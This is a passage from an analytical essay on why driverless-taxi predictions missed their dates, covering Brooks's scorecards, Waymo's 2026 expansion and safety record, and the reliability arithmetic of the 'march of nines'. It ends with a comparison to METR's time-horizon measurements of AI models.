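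The first dispute soon arose over Waymo, which during 2019 carried passengers in Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix, with no driver in the car. Brooks refused to count this as a driverless taxi service because Chandler was not a major city, Waymo had approved the riders beforehand, a remote human safety driver covered every ride, and the cars did not run in the rain. The objection about rain fails, since his prediction allowed for limits on weather, but the others are fair. Brooks's scorecard for 2020 gives 2022 as the earliest year for the first such service, and his later ones give 2021, although he says he has never changed the original text.

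Brooks was too pessimistic about San Francisco. In January 2023, as quoted in Slashdot's *Rodney Brooks Reviews 5-Year-Old Predictions* (2023), he expected things to go "even slower than I thought five years ago", and thought self-driving taxis were decades from making a profit. A year later, a Los Angeles Times column described the sceptics as "ultimately validated" because the authorities had ordered robotaxis off the streets after traffic jams and injuries. The order applied to Cruise, but Waymo kept operating and provided four million rides in 2024. By January 2025, Brooks (2025) wrote that Waymo's San Francisco service "looks and feels like" the one he had ruled out before 2032, and acknowledged that it had come "8 years earlier than I predicted".

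He did not score it as a miss, however. He added a new category to his scorecard, "hemming and hawing", for cases where something looks like what he predicted but falls short of what the companies had promised. His main reason was the cars' use of remote assistance. He cited reports that staff sent advice to a car every one to two miles, and argued that paying them reduces the savings expected from removing the driver.

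In January 2019, long before Waymo's success in San Francisco, Brooks wrote that driverless meant no human driver in the vehicle "or even operating it remotely", so he did not invent this condition to rescue his prediction. But advising a car is different from operating it, and the 2018 prediction has no condition about remote staff. It requires a free choice of stops, which Brooks noted that Uber, Lyft and ordinary taxis already offered.

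Brooks has a better defence in the prediction's wording about stops, though he emphasises it less. He took two dozen Waymo rides in San Francisco in 2025, and in his scorecard for 2026 he complains that the car decides where to pick him up and rarely drops him right at his house, whereas a human driver would normally stop at the door. On a strict reading, Waymo had therefore not delivered what the prediction described, but a short walk is minor compared with eight years.

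Brooks's latest review, dated 26 July 2026, makes the remote-assistance defence harder to accept. He settled several predictions early, including the one about 50 cities, for which he agreed to count services "where a remote human operator can intervene", as long as no safety driver sits in the front. Relaxing the rule did not affect the result, since Waymo had no realistic chance of reaching 50 cities before 2028. Under the same rule, the 2032 prediction would be a miss, apart from the question of stops, but he left it open. The fairest score is probably a miss of nearly eight years, with some credit for the stops.

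In January 2026, Brooks judged that his predictions had held up well and were, if anything, "a little too optimistic". Some were too optimistic. He had expected a city to close an area to human drivers by 2031, and now thinks that only Singapore might have considered it. But he has more often been too pessimistic about robotaxis. As late as July 2026, he expected Waymo to double from five cities to ten over the year, and by September it was in 14.

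His record also shows that accuracy depends on the exact claim. He was right that executives' dates were far too early and that driverless taxis would spread slowly from city to city, but wrong about how soon one company could make a taxi service work well in one difficult city. Christiano, who knew much less about robots, was off by about three years in the other direction.

### Experts, executives and headlines

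Company leaders made the clearest errors. Ford, Nissan and Baidu had all named a product and a year, so Christiano blames too few people when he attributes the impression of wild optimism to high valuations, vague headlines and Musk.

Some of these forecasts came from experts in the technology, so it is wrong to say that experts in general doubted them. Andrew Ng, who expected large numbers of driverless cars on the road by 2019, was Baidu's chief scientist and one of the best-known machine-learning researchers. Urmson had worked on driverless cars since the DARPA races. But both worked for companies with a self-driving project to promote, while the three engineers who talked to Christiano were giving a private opinion. Forecasters' situations may have affected the dates they gave as much as their knowledge did, although Pratt was cautious even while representing a carmaker.

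Newspapers made the difference larger, because a chief executive who promises a car in 2021 is usually more likely to get a headline than an engineer who thinks it will take much longer or who has no idea. Someone following the subject in the news in 2016 would have seen many dates around 2020 and had little reason to suspect that machine-learning researchers were leaning towards 2027, or that some of the people building the cars thought even 2023 unlikely.

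## What happened to the predictions after 2018?

Companies began to withdraw their predicted launch dates around 2018. They gave up on building a car that could drive anywhere, postponed their launches, and in most cases eventually sold or closed their self-driving divisions. Waymo continued, and its service is now large enough that people disagree about whether the predictions were wrong or only late.

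### The dates slip

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself, with a safety driver on board, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the safety driver had been looking at a phone and that the software did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber suspended self-driving tests on public roads until that December.

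John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, told a *Wall Street Journal* conference in November 2018 that "autonomy always will have some constraints". He doubted that a car would ever drive itself in all weathers and seasons, so the head of the leading company had given up on Level 5. The next month Waymo opened a paid taxi service outside Phoenix, with safety drivers still in the cars. Waymo didn't offer the general public rides without safety drivers until October 2020.

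In April 2019, Jim Hackett, who had replaced Mark Fields as Ford's chief executive, said, "We overestimated the arrival of autonomous vehicles." He kept the 2021 launch date but warned that the car's uses would be narrow because the problem was so complex. Ford had always planned a taxi for only parts of some cities, so the new element was a carmaker's chief executive saying publicly that the industry had misjudged the timing. Later that month, Musk promised a million robotaxis for 2020. A year later, Ford moved its launch to 2022, citing the pandemic.

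In July 2019, Dan Ammann dropped Cruise's plan to launch its service in San Francisco that year. He said the company would do more test driving instead, but he set no new date. Members of the public first rode in Cruise's driverless cars there in February 2022, a little over two years after the original deadline. This was one of the shorter delays among the missed predictions, though the company still failed.

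### The sales and closures

In December 2020, Uber gave its self-driving unit to the start-up Aurora in exchange for shares and invested $400 million in Aurora as part of the deal. Lyft sold its unit to a Toyota subsidiary for $550 million in April 2021. John Zimmer had forecast that most Lyft rides would be driverless that year.

Argo AI, which Ford and Volkswagen had financed, closed in October 2022, and Ford wrote off $2.7 billion. Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, said that "profitable, fully autonomous vehicles at scale are a long way off" and that Ford would not necessarily have to create the technology itself. He meant that Ford could not see when it would recover its investment. He was not denying that a driverless taxi could work, and by then Waymo and Cruise were both running some.

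For most of 2023 Cruise looked like Waymo's strongest competitor. In August California let both companies charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. On 2 October a car with a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over while she was trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Three weeks later the state suspended Cruise's driverless permits and accused the company of withholding footage of the dragging. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it, citing the time and money needed to expand and growing competition. In May 2025 Brooks came across one of the old Cruise cars, named Birdie, at a charging station in the San Francisco area. Its orange paint was gone, and a person was driving it again.

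These closures show that turning a working car into a business took longer than most boards were willing to fund. They don't show that driverless taxis were impossible, because Waymo was using broadly similar methods and did not close. Uber has since come back as a customer. *‘They've Had Their Fair Share of Issues’* (Yildirim, 2026) reported that Uber's chief executive expects to commit more than $10 billion to autonomous vehicles over the coming years. In August 2026, other companies' driverless cars were available through Uber's app in seven cities.

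### 82,000 cars that Waymo did not buy

Waymo's expectations are easier to measure than most because in 2018 it arranged to buy up to 82,000 vehicles. In March it announced a deal with Jaguar for up to 20,000 electric cars, which the companies said would be enough for a million trips a day. In May it agreed with Fiat Chrysler on up to 62,000 minivans.

According to an estimate Brooks quotes, Waymo had about 800 cars in San Francisco, 500 in Los Angeles, 400 in Phoenix, 100 in Austin and 36 in Atlanta in August 2025. The total was 1,836, or 2.2% of the 82,000. Waymo had announced that May that it would take no more deliveries from Jaguar and would fit out another 2,000 Jaguars with a partner in Arizona, so Jaguar did not cause the shortfall.

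Both orders were for maximum numbers of cars, and the right to buy 62,000 minivans costs far less than the minivans themselves. Waymo may have wanted the option in case things went well, or it may have wanted publicity. But a company that expected to have under 2,000 cars seven years later would not have needed such a large agreement. Waymo was among the more careful companies in its public forecasts, and it apparently prepared for a fleet dozens of times larger than the one it got.

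### Waymo in late 2026

The fleet has grown quickly since then. Waymo's recall filings in November 2026 covered 4,488 vehicles, according to the forecasting service FutureSearch.

Counts of the places Waymo serves vary by source. Aguilar Prieto (2026), in the CNN report *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, cites the company's figure of 13 operating areas for November. Holt (2026), in *Waymo robotaxi rides are now open to the public*, counted 14 cities in September, as did Compton. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, gives 15 metropolitan areas. Hong (2026), in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*, found 15 cities on Waymo's own map at the end of October.

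The best-supported figure is 14, because each place can be checked by name. Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, reproduces a table with the fleet and service area in each place: San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Austin, Atlanta, Miami, Nashville, Dallas, Orlando, Houston, San Antonio, Denver, San Diego and Tampa. Herger's text gives the number as 13, although the table has 14 rows, and adds that it is really 15 with San Jose. San Jose is now part of one continuous Bay Area service, so counting it separately adds a city but not a new service area. Counting it separately may also explain the 15 on Waymo's map.

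Waymo seems to have reached its tenth city in late February 2026. Hong gives six metropolitan areas in early February. Pichai (2026), in *Q1 2026 earnings call*, told Alphabet's investors in late April that Waymo was in 11 major US cities, the latest being Nashville, where it had launched a few weeks before. The tenth city must therefore have come between early February and the Nashville launch. In late February, the financial site Fintool ran a headline about Waymo's expansion to ten US cities, its largest in a single day. The new cities were Dallas, Houston, Orlando and San Antonio.

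The tenth city opened to members of the public in late February 2026, about two years and seven months after the deadline in Christiano's bets. If a city counts only once anyone can hail a ride, the tenth was, at the earliest, Nashville in April, because Waymo did not open San Antonio to everyone until 14 October.

| Date | US cities | Rides a week | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | 5 | Not given | Brooks |
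| Early February 2026 | 6 | Over 400,000 | Hong |
| Late February 2026 | 10 | Not given | Fintool |
| Late April 2026 | 11 | Over 500,000 | Pichai |
| Early September 2026 | 14 | Not given | Holt |
| Late October 2026 | 15, probably with San Jose | Not given | Hong |

Alphabet has said less about Waymo's ride numbers since the spring. In April Pichai said that Waymo had passed 500,000 rides a week, double the figure from less than a year earlier. In July he mentioned a new vehicle but gave no number of rides (Pichai, 2026, *Q2 2026 earnings call*). In November the company was still saying "more than half a million". According to FutureSearch, Waymo had aimed for one million paid rides a week by the end of 2026. Pichai did not repeat that target in April or July, and it now looks out of reach.

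The real number is probably somewhat above half a million. State data compiled by Hubbard put California's record September at about 357,000 rides a week. By Herger's table, California had roughly 2,150 of Waymo's 3,800 cars, or 57%. If cars elsewhere are as busy as the Californian ones, the national total is

357,000 ÷ 0.57 ≈ 630,000 rides a week.

Herger estimates four million rides a month, or over 900,000 a week. That estimate assumes 1.4 million monthly rides in the San Francisco Bay Area alone, but all of California had only about 1.5 million in September.

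In the third quarter of 2026, 47.9% of Waymo's miles in California had no passenger on board, up from 41.1% the quarter before. Total distance grew by 18% while the number of rides fell by 3%. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, that cars may have been preparing new territory, or that a pause in freeway service may have left them badly spread out, but the data don't show which. Taxis with human drivers also cruise empty, so not all of these miles are wasted, but the rising share is a bad sign for a company that has to show it can make money.

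Whether Waymo can make a profit is still unknown. Alphabet reports Waymo's results together with those of several other ventures, and the group lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter on revenue of $372 million. Investors still gave Waymo $16 billion in February, at a valuation of $126 billion. Waymo said the money would help it expand to more than 20 additional cities during the year, including London and Tokyo. By the end of October it had added nine cities in the United States.

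### How safe the cars are

Waymo's cars crash much less than people do, at least on the roads where they have done most of their driving. *What California regulators want from Waymo* (Nusca, 2026) reports Waymo's figures for more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. The cars had 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone than comparable human drivers would have had over that distance, 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or worse, and 93% fewer that injured a pedestrian.

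Waymo calculated these figures about its own cars. In 2025 its researchers published an earlier, peer-reviewed version of the comparison in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*, which covered 56.7 million miles and found 85% fewer crashes with serious or worse injuries. The two results agree fairly well, which is reassuring, though Waymo staff wrote both.

The comparison favors robotaxis partly because they spend over 40% of their miles in California empty, while a car with a human driver always has at least one person in it who can get hurt. Some crashes that would have injured a driver therefore injure nobody. That is a real benefit, but it doesn't come from better driving. Empty cars can't explain the result for pedestrians, who are just as exposed to an empty car as to a full one.

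Deaths are harder to compare because they are rare. At the American rate of about one death per 90 million miles, people driving 270 million miles would cause about three deaths on average. By chance, they would cause none about one time in twenty.

On 11 November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from driverless freeway trips, calling them an imminent hazard to public safety. The ban followed two incidents described in *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026). On 5 November three Waymo cars drove into a construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame, and the next day another tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. Waymo said nobody was hurt on US 101. The company had already stopped its freeway rides in May after similar incidents, recalled 3,871 vehicles to change their software,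 and resumed the rides in late July. After the ban it paused freeway rides in all five areas where it offered them.

The ban and the crash figures are compatible. Waymo only opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025, so city streets probably account for most of the 270 million miles. A car can also have an excellent average record and still make a mistake that no competent driver would repeat. Brooks rode on Highway 101 in a Google car in 2012, and 14 years later the highway is closed to Waymo's driverless cars.

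Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told *Fortune* that the public will want robotaxis to be "magnitudes safer" than human drivers. An 82% cut is a bit less than one order of magnitude, and a 95% cut is a bit more.

### Tesla, Zoox and Baidu

Waymo's American competitors were far smaller at the start of 2026. Tesla opened its Austin service with about 30 cars, each with an employee in the front passenger seat. Musk said in October 2025 that Tesla would have 500 cars there by the end of the year, then in November that the fleet would double, which would make about 60. He had also wanted the service to be in Phoenix, San Francisco, Miami, Las Vegas, Dallas and Houston by the end of 2025, but Brooks found it in none of them. In December Tesla reportedly began driving some cars in Austin with nobody on board, but customer rides still had a monitor.

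Zoox, which Amazon owns, went straight to a vehicle without a steering wheel. In January 2026 it was giving free rides in small parts of Las Vegas and San Francisco to people who had applied. Brooks placed it about two years behind Waymo. He thinks if these two companies fail, nobody else in the United States will be able to raise money to try again for many years.

The closest match to Waymo is Baidu's Apollo Go in China. Baidu reported that the service reached 250,000 driverless rides a week in October 2025, the level Waymo had reported that April. Baidu's executives had forecast that driverless cars would be on sale to Chinese consumers in 2020 and that mass production would be fully under way by 2021, but the company, like Waymo, ended up with a taxi fleet instead.

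### Does a robotaxi with remote helpers count?

In January 2026 Brooks reviewed his slide of twenty executives' predictions again and wrote of the eighteen that had come due, "NONE of them have happened yet." That "yet" means the predictions were still unfulfilled, which is a stronger claim than that they missed their dates. By then Waymo had given more than 20 million rides with nobody in the driver's seat. Brooks is unimpressed because people help the cars remotely. He argues that a Waymo looks like Level 4 to an outside observer but is "somewhat less than that in reality."

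Andrej Karpathy, who led the AI work on Tesla's self-driving software from 2017 to 2022, made a similar point in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that, in some sense, the companies haven't removed the person but "moved them to somewhere where you can't see them". He added that he did not know how Waymo's system works.

"Either you need a human driver behind the wheel, or you don't," Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, said in a June 2025 interview, adding that everything else is nuance. SAE International's definitions support his view, since they distinguish advising a car that keeps driving itself from driving it.

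This dispute doesn't change how many of the old forecasts turned out. Ford did not put a driverless car into commercial service in 2021, with or without remote helpers. Nissan did not sell one to consumers in 2020, and most Lyft rides did not become driverless. The dispute does affect vague forecasts about the whole industry. In October 2017, Jensen Huang of Nvidia predicted that fully autonomous cars would be on the road within four years. Waymo's cars were driving the public around the suburbs of Phoenix in October 2020, so whether Huang was right depends on whether a car that gets remote advice counts as fully autonomous. Anthony Foxx's forecast of driverless cars all over the world by 2025 raises the same question, though it is at least as hard to decide what counts as "all over the world".

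How often people help the cars also matters. Brooks, writing in January, believed that a person stepped in every few miles. Companies did not publish the rate, so he assumed that what Cruise had admitted about its own cars was also true of Waymo's unless Waymo clearly said otherwise. California's data for the third quarter of 2026 list 161,824 stops at which Waymo's remote staff helped a car. Over 33.3 million miles, that is one stop about every 206 miles, or four per hundred rides. This count may not be comparable with Brooks's estimate, because it could leave out advice sent to cars that kept moving. But if the count is anywhere near complete, Brooks's estimate of how often people stepped in was far too high.

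It also weakens his economic argument that the cost of staff cancels the savings from doing without a driver. If each stop takes up five minutes of somebody's time, a hundred rides need 20 minutes of remote help. A human driver who spent 20 minutes on each of those rides would work 2,000 minutes, so the helpers would do about 1% as much work. The advice itself therefore looks cheap, but this estimate leaves out the hours helpers spend waiting for a request, the cleaners, and the gig workers, whom Waymo pays about $20 a job. Those costs could be considerable.

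Brooks has a better argument about the situations where the cars need human help. In November 2025, a FedEx driver outside Brooks's house, on a steep street in San Francisco, was unloading a pallet that stuck out past the side of the truck. An empty Waymo came down the hill and tried to squeeze by. Brooks walked straight at it until it backed off, but it tried twice more. After a long wait, it turned and went back up the hill. The way it did so made him think a remote worker had directed it, though he can't be sure. He is surely right that most human drivers would have understood the problem at once and turned round.

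The San Francisco power cut of 20 December 2025 tested both views. Drivers are supposed to treat a junction with dead traffic lights as a four-way stop, and Waymo had designed its cars to do the same. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. If "self-driving" means that nobody has to be at the wheel, the cars met that definition in most of those crossings, and the ones that stopped did what Level 4 requires when a system reaches its limits, which is to get to a safe state without a human driver. Stopping in the lane can count as a safe state.

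Waymo's cars failed as a replacement for taxi drivers when they blocked junctions while waiting for a person's confirmation. Waymo suspended the service and directed the fleet to pull over and park. Ordinary taxis could keep going because each had its own driver to make the decision.

This weakness doesn't show up in an average such as four stops per hundred rides. Waymo's remote staff now deal with about 1,760 stops across California on a normal day. If one in four of those 7,000 dark signals had led to a request, San Francisco alone would have produced about that many in one day, most of them after dark, when the outage had spread. Confused human drivers don't all need help from the same few people at the same moment. A company can staff for the average cheaply, but staffing for the worst evening of the year costs much more.

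Waymo said it had set up the confirmation checks during its early deployment "out of an abundance of caution". It promised an update that would send the cars word of a power cut so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. Brooks thought the checks looked like a debugging feature that engineers should have made unnecessary before putting so many cars on the road, and that Waymo was now going to remove a safety feature because it had too few people to operate it.

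Dolgov has the better case if most forecasts are read literally, because they promised a car without a driver, and a person who confirms that a junction is clear is not driving. But Brooks is right that listeners took the promise to mean a car that could operate without human help. He also asks what would happen if San Francisco's next big earthquake brought down the mobile phone network along with the traffic lights. The cars would then have to manage without remote help, and no outage so far has shown whether they can.

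## Why did a good demonstration take so long to become a service?

In about 2014, Andrej Karpathy rode around Palo Alto in a car from the Google project that became Waymo. The car drove perfectly, and he thought the technology was very close, as he told Patel in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. The date is uncertain because he also connects the ride with joining Tesla, which he did in 2017. On either date, Waymo's driverless service outside Phoenix was still years away.

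A visitor can learn very little about how often a car fails from one perfect ride. If one car completes 90% of its rides without a mistake and another completes 99.99%, the second fails a thousand times less often, but it is only about 1.1 times as likely (0.9999/0.9) to give the visitor a perfect ride.

### The march of nines

Karpathy calls the work that remains after a good demonstration "a march of nines". Each nine is a tenfold cut in the failure rate. Working 90% of the time is the first nine, 99% is the second, and 99.9% is the third. In his experience, "every single nine is the same amount of work". By that rule, a team that needs its car to succeed 99.999% of the time has done only a fifth of the work when it reaches 90%, though the percentages make the job look nine tenths finished.

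Progress also gets harder to see. A regular passenger would notice if bad rides went from one in ten to one in a hundred. Hardly anyone takes enough rides to notice an improvement from one in a thousand to one in ten thousand, although by Karpathy's rule that improvement takes engineers just as much work. An investor or journalist who tried the cars every year would have seen rapid improvement at first and then very little.

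Karpathy now describes himself as "extremely unimpressed by demos". He gives the least credit to demos prepared for an audience, and a bit more to those people can try themselves. He thinks the gap between demo and product is widest where failures have serious consequences. Many companies can sell software that works 99% of the time and fix it as customers complain, but a robotaxi company that tried this would injure people.

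Karpathy's claim that each nine of reliability takes the same amount of work is a rule of thumb. He spent five years on the problem, but he gave Patel no figures for staff, money or miles. There are good reasons to expect later nines to take more work than earlier ones.

### Rare events in a large fleet

Vincent Vanhoucke, an engineer at Waymo, explained one of them in a February 2025 interview. He said Waymo's fleet encounters something that an ordinary driver might meet once in a lifetime "pretty much every week, or maybe every month". Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year for 60 years covers 720,000 miles. Waymo's cars covered 33.3 million miles in California in the third quarter of 2026, or about 2.5 million a week, so they should now meet a once-in-a-lifetime event there three or four times a week.

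Engineers call these events the long tail. Each is rare, but together they are common enough to matter. The famous example is the woman in a wheelchair chasing a duck. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of situation that a car would mishandle, and each comes up once in 100 million miles. The car would then fail about once every 10,000 miles. Teaching it to handle one kind would remove one ten-thousandth of its failures, so gaining one nine, a tenfold reduction in failures, would mean dealing with 9,000 kinds. In a million miles of test driving, engineers would encounter only about 100 of them.

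No team can work through such a list one item at a time, so the car has to handle situations it hasn't seen before. Machine learning was weak at this. Drago Anguelov, a Waymo vice president, said in a 2021 talk that driving has one advantage over other kinds of robotics, because the cars can record many people doing the task well. But he said that making machine learning reliable where there are almost no examples was "an open research problem". Waymo therefore combined learned systems with rules and knowledge from experts, which takes more human work.

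Reliability engineers have a standard way to describe diminishing returns of this kind. Perrone (2024), in *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines*, applies it to cars by assuming that the failure rate falls as a power of the miles driven in testing:

failure rate = α × (miles)^(−β).

Here α sets the starting level and β measures how quickly the team learns from its failures. To cut the rate tenfold, the team has to multiply its total miles by 10^(1/β), which is 100 if β is 0.5 and over 2,000 if β is 0.3. In Perrone's worked example, a car that starts with about one failure per hundred miles needs four trillion test miles, more than Americans drive in a year, to match a rate of one death per 100 million miles, even if β is 0.5.

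Perrone runs a self-driving systems company and wrote the paper with the help of AI tools. He chose his values of β to illustrate the model and did not fit them to any fleet's record. Waymo's record suggests these values are far too pessimistic for the best company. Its cars achieved their low injury rate over 270 million miles, a tiny fraction of four trillion. Either Waymo learned much more from each mile than the model allows, or most of its improvement came from other sources, such as simulated driving, better learning methods and a careful choice of streets. The general shape of the model is still plausible. If each nine requires many times more experience than the one before, a team can keep up a steady pace only by expanding its fleet, simulations and computing very quickly.

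Patel suggested to Karpathy that much of the time instead went on giving cars reliable perception and enough common sense to understand, for instance, a person in the road waving traffic on. On this view, the early cars lacked basic parts of the skill of driving and needed more than polishing. Karpathy did not fully agree, and said it is unclear how much of what was missing newer AI models supply. Both explanations are probably partly right. Perception did improve greatly, but the Waymo that kept trying to squeeze past a FedEx pallet seems to have misjudged the situation, and better perception alone would not have helped it much.

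Some of the delay had little to do with the cars' driving. Karpathy mentions law, insurance, public attitudes and people who stop a robotaxi by putting a traffic cone on it. He also thinks Waymo's fleet stayed small because the cars cost too much to build, run and maintain, though he says he has no inside knowledge of the company. A company could therefore make its cars drive reliably enough and still have years of other work left.

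### The arithmetic of failure

A simple model shows how much reliability a service needs. Assume that a car fails at random at a constant average rate, and let M be its mean time between failures. Divide a trip of length t into n short slices. The chance of a failure in each slice is about t/(nM), so the chance of getting through all of them is (1 − t/(nM))^n. As the slices get shorter, this approaches

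P(no failure during t) = exp(−t/M).

The 50% horizon is the length of trip that the car completes half the time. Setting exp(−t/M) equal to ½ gives

t = M × ln 2 ≈ 0.69 M.

A car that averages ten hours between failures thus has a 50% horizon of just under seven hours. That may sound impressive, but the car will fail on about one in ten of its one-hour trips. For 99.9% success on a one-hour trip, the mean time between failures has to be

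M = 1 hour ÷ (−ln 0.999) ≈ 1,000 hours.

| One-hour trips completed without failure | Mean time between failures | Distance between failures at 30 mph | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.4 hours | 43 miles | 1 hour |
| 90% | 9.5 hours | 285 miles | 6.6 hours |
| 99% | 99.5 hours | 3,000 miles | 69 hours |
| 99.9% | 1,000 hours | 30,000 miles | 690 hours |
| 99.99% | 10,000 hours | 300,000 miles | 6,900 hours |

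Human drivers set a high standard. Chris Urmson put the rate for Americans at one accident-causing mistake every 100,000 miles, or one every 3,300 hours at 30 miles an hour. A car that matched them would complete about 99.97% of one-hour trips without such a mistake. Deaths are a far higher standard to match, because they occur only about once every three million hours of driving.

The meaning of "90%" depends on what counts as a failure and on the unit of work, and Karpathy specified neither. A car that succeeds on 90% of its rides is much better than one that succeeds on 90% of its miles. But each added nine cuts the failure rate tenfold with either unit, so the idea of marching through nines still applies even if nobody agrees on which nine a car has reached.

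Real failures cluster, whereas the model assumes they are evenly spread. The San Francisco power cut confused many cars at once, and a car may fail at almost every junction of a certain kind and almost never elsewhere. A company can take advantage of this by refusing the trips most likely to fail. If 5% of trips account for 90% of the failures, refusing them cuts the failure rate on the rest to 0.10/0.95 of what it was, or about a tenth. The company gains a nine without improving the software. This helps explain why driverless cars first reached the public as taxis on selected streets, and why Waymo could open outside Phoenix so many years before anyone could offer a car that went everywhere. A company that does this still needs a tenfold improvement in the software later, when it adds the difficult streets.

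### How many miles show that a car is safe

Companies also had trouble finding out how reliable their cars were. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they kill no more people per mile than human drivers do. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. If F is the chance of a death in any one mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − F)^n.

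Now suppose a fleet has driven n miles without a death. If its true rate were as bad as the human one, such a run would have had a probability of R^n. To claim with 95% confidence that the cars are at least as safe, the run has to be long enough to make that probability only 5%:

R^n = 0.05

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles.

To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars cause deaths no more often than human drivers do, the cars would have to drive about three times the average distance between deaths in human driving without killing anyone, because −ln(0.05) is almost exactly 3. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance, which is about 275 million miles. Google's 55 cars had covered about 1.3 million miles by the end of 2015, less than half of one per cent of the total.

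A single demonstration is weak evidence of reliability. By the same formula, one perfect ride shows at 95% confidence only that the car succeeds at least 5% of the time. Showing a success rate of at least 99.9% at the same confidence level takes about 3,000 perfect rides in a row.

A fleet would have to drive at least 275 million miles to show that its death rate is below the human one, and that is enough only if nobody dies. One death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. A regulator might also want to know the death rate itself. Kalra and Paddock calculated that measuring it to within 20% would require 96 deaths. At the human rate, that takes 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for a fleet of a hundred cars.

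If a regulator accepted 50% confidence, which carmakers sometimes use for components, 64 million miles would be enough. Leaving motorcycles out of the human death rate would lower that rate and raise the required distance. The calculation also assumes the car doesn't change, but companies update their software all the time. Miles driven by an old version are useful evidence about a new one, but not equivalent to miles driven by the new version itself.

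RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) describes the resulting dilemma. It could be impossible to measure the cars' safety accurately until very large numbers are on the road. Deploying them early might make them improve faster and save more lives overall, but a bad crash might turn the public against the whole industry.

Waymo began carrying the general public in driverless cars without waiting for proof that they matched the human death rate. The cars passed 270 million miles only in 2026, more than five years later. Injuries are far more common than deaths, at a reported 77 per 100 million miles, so a fleet that injures nobody can show that it matches the human injury rate in just under four million miles. Kalra and Paddock's hundred cars would cover that distance in about two months. The difficulty of proving safety therefore explains only part of the delay.

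The difficulty of measurement probably also slowed development, because engineers rely on failures to tell whether a software change has helped. If they want to see 96 failures of some kind before trusting the result, a car that fails every 1,000 miles will supply them in 96,000 miles. Once the car fails a tenth as often, it takes 960,000. As a car improves, its developers therefore learn less per mile about its remaining faults, unless they can reproduce the rare cases in simulation.

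### Tesla on the road and AI models in tests

METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own, compared the speed of progress in driving and other fields in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025). The paper measures every field by its 50% horizon. For most tasks, this is the length of task that an AI completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. For driving, it is how long a car can go before there is a 50% chance that it has needed human intervention.

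| Domain | 50% horizon, 2025 | Rate of improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics contests and science questions | About 50 to 200 minutes or more | Doubling every 2 to 6 months |
| Using a computer through its screen | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Driving with Tesla's system | Not comparable | 0.6 doublings a year, or one every 20 months |

For software and reasoning, METR took existing tests, measured or estimated how long people need for each question, and fitted a curve relating that time to the AI's chance of success. Some of the human times are rough. For one programming test, the author estimated them from his memory of how long such problems took him when he was preparing for job interviews.

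The Tesla estimate came from a different source, Tesla FSD Tracker, a website that collects owners' reports through surveys and two apps. METR took the average distance between disengagements. It left out software versions with few miles, gave city and highway driving equal weight, and converted distance to time by assuming speeds of 30 miles an hour in cities and 60 on highways. It then multiplied by ln 2 to get the 50% horizon, as in the constant-rate model.

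Those data have serious problems. Owners choose when to switch the system on, and many will use it only where they expect it to work. They may also take over because the car is slow or annoying, so a disengagement doesn't necessarily mean the car was about to crash. The distance between disengagements would understate progress if owners tried the system on harder roads as the software improved, and overstate it if they learned to avoid the system's weak points.

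METR thinks the larger problem is that Tesla is probably far behind Waymo, and Waymo does not publish the data needed for the same calculation. Waymo has claimed thousands of miles between interventions since 2017, though METR isn't sure what the claim means. Even if the claim is taken at face value, thousands of miles between interventions would not be enough for a large driverless service. At 5,000 miles, Waymo's current California fleet would need about 72 interventions a day, with no employee at the wheel to take over.

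The comparison is also between a product used on real roads and AI models taking tests. METR expects any test to be easier than real work in the same field, partly because developers can train on tasks that are easy to run and mark. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) suggests how large the gap could be. It finds that, at 80% success, horizons extrapolated from METR's are 33 times as long as those OpenAI reports for its own research work, and 41 times as long as Google's. It also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolation implied. Naam's comparison is imperfect too, because the test horizons at those dates are projections and the companies' tasks are not METR's. But some of the difference between Tesla's 20 months and software's two to six could arise because Tesla's product was measured on roads and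 the AI models on tests.

Software horizons have kept growing since the July 2025 comparison. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that they doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of about five hours, and Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, reached about 12. These point estimates imply a doubling every two months, but the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the true growth could have been almost nothing or many times larger. Few of the test tasks are that long, and for many of the long ones METR has only an estimate of the time a person would need.

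Nobody has a dependable figure for how long the time horizon is now. In May 2026, METR added a still newer model to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, along with a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that the abilities most relevant to AI research are growing quickly and becoming harder to measure.

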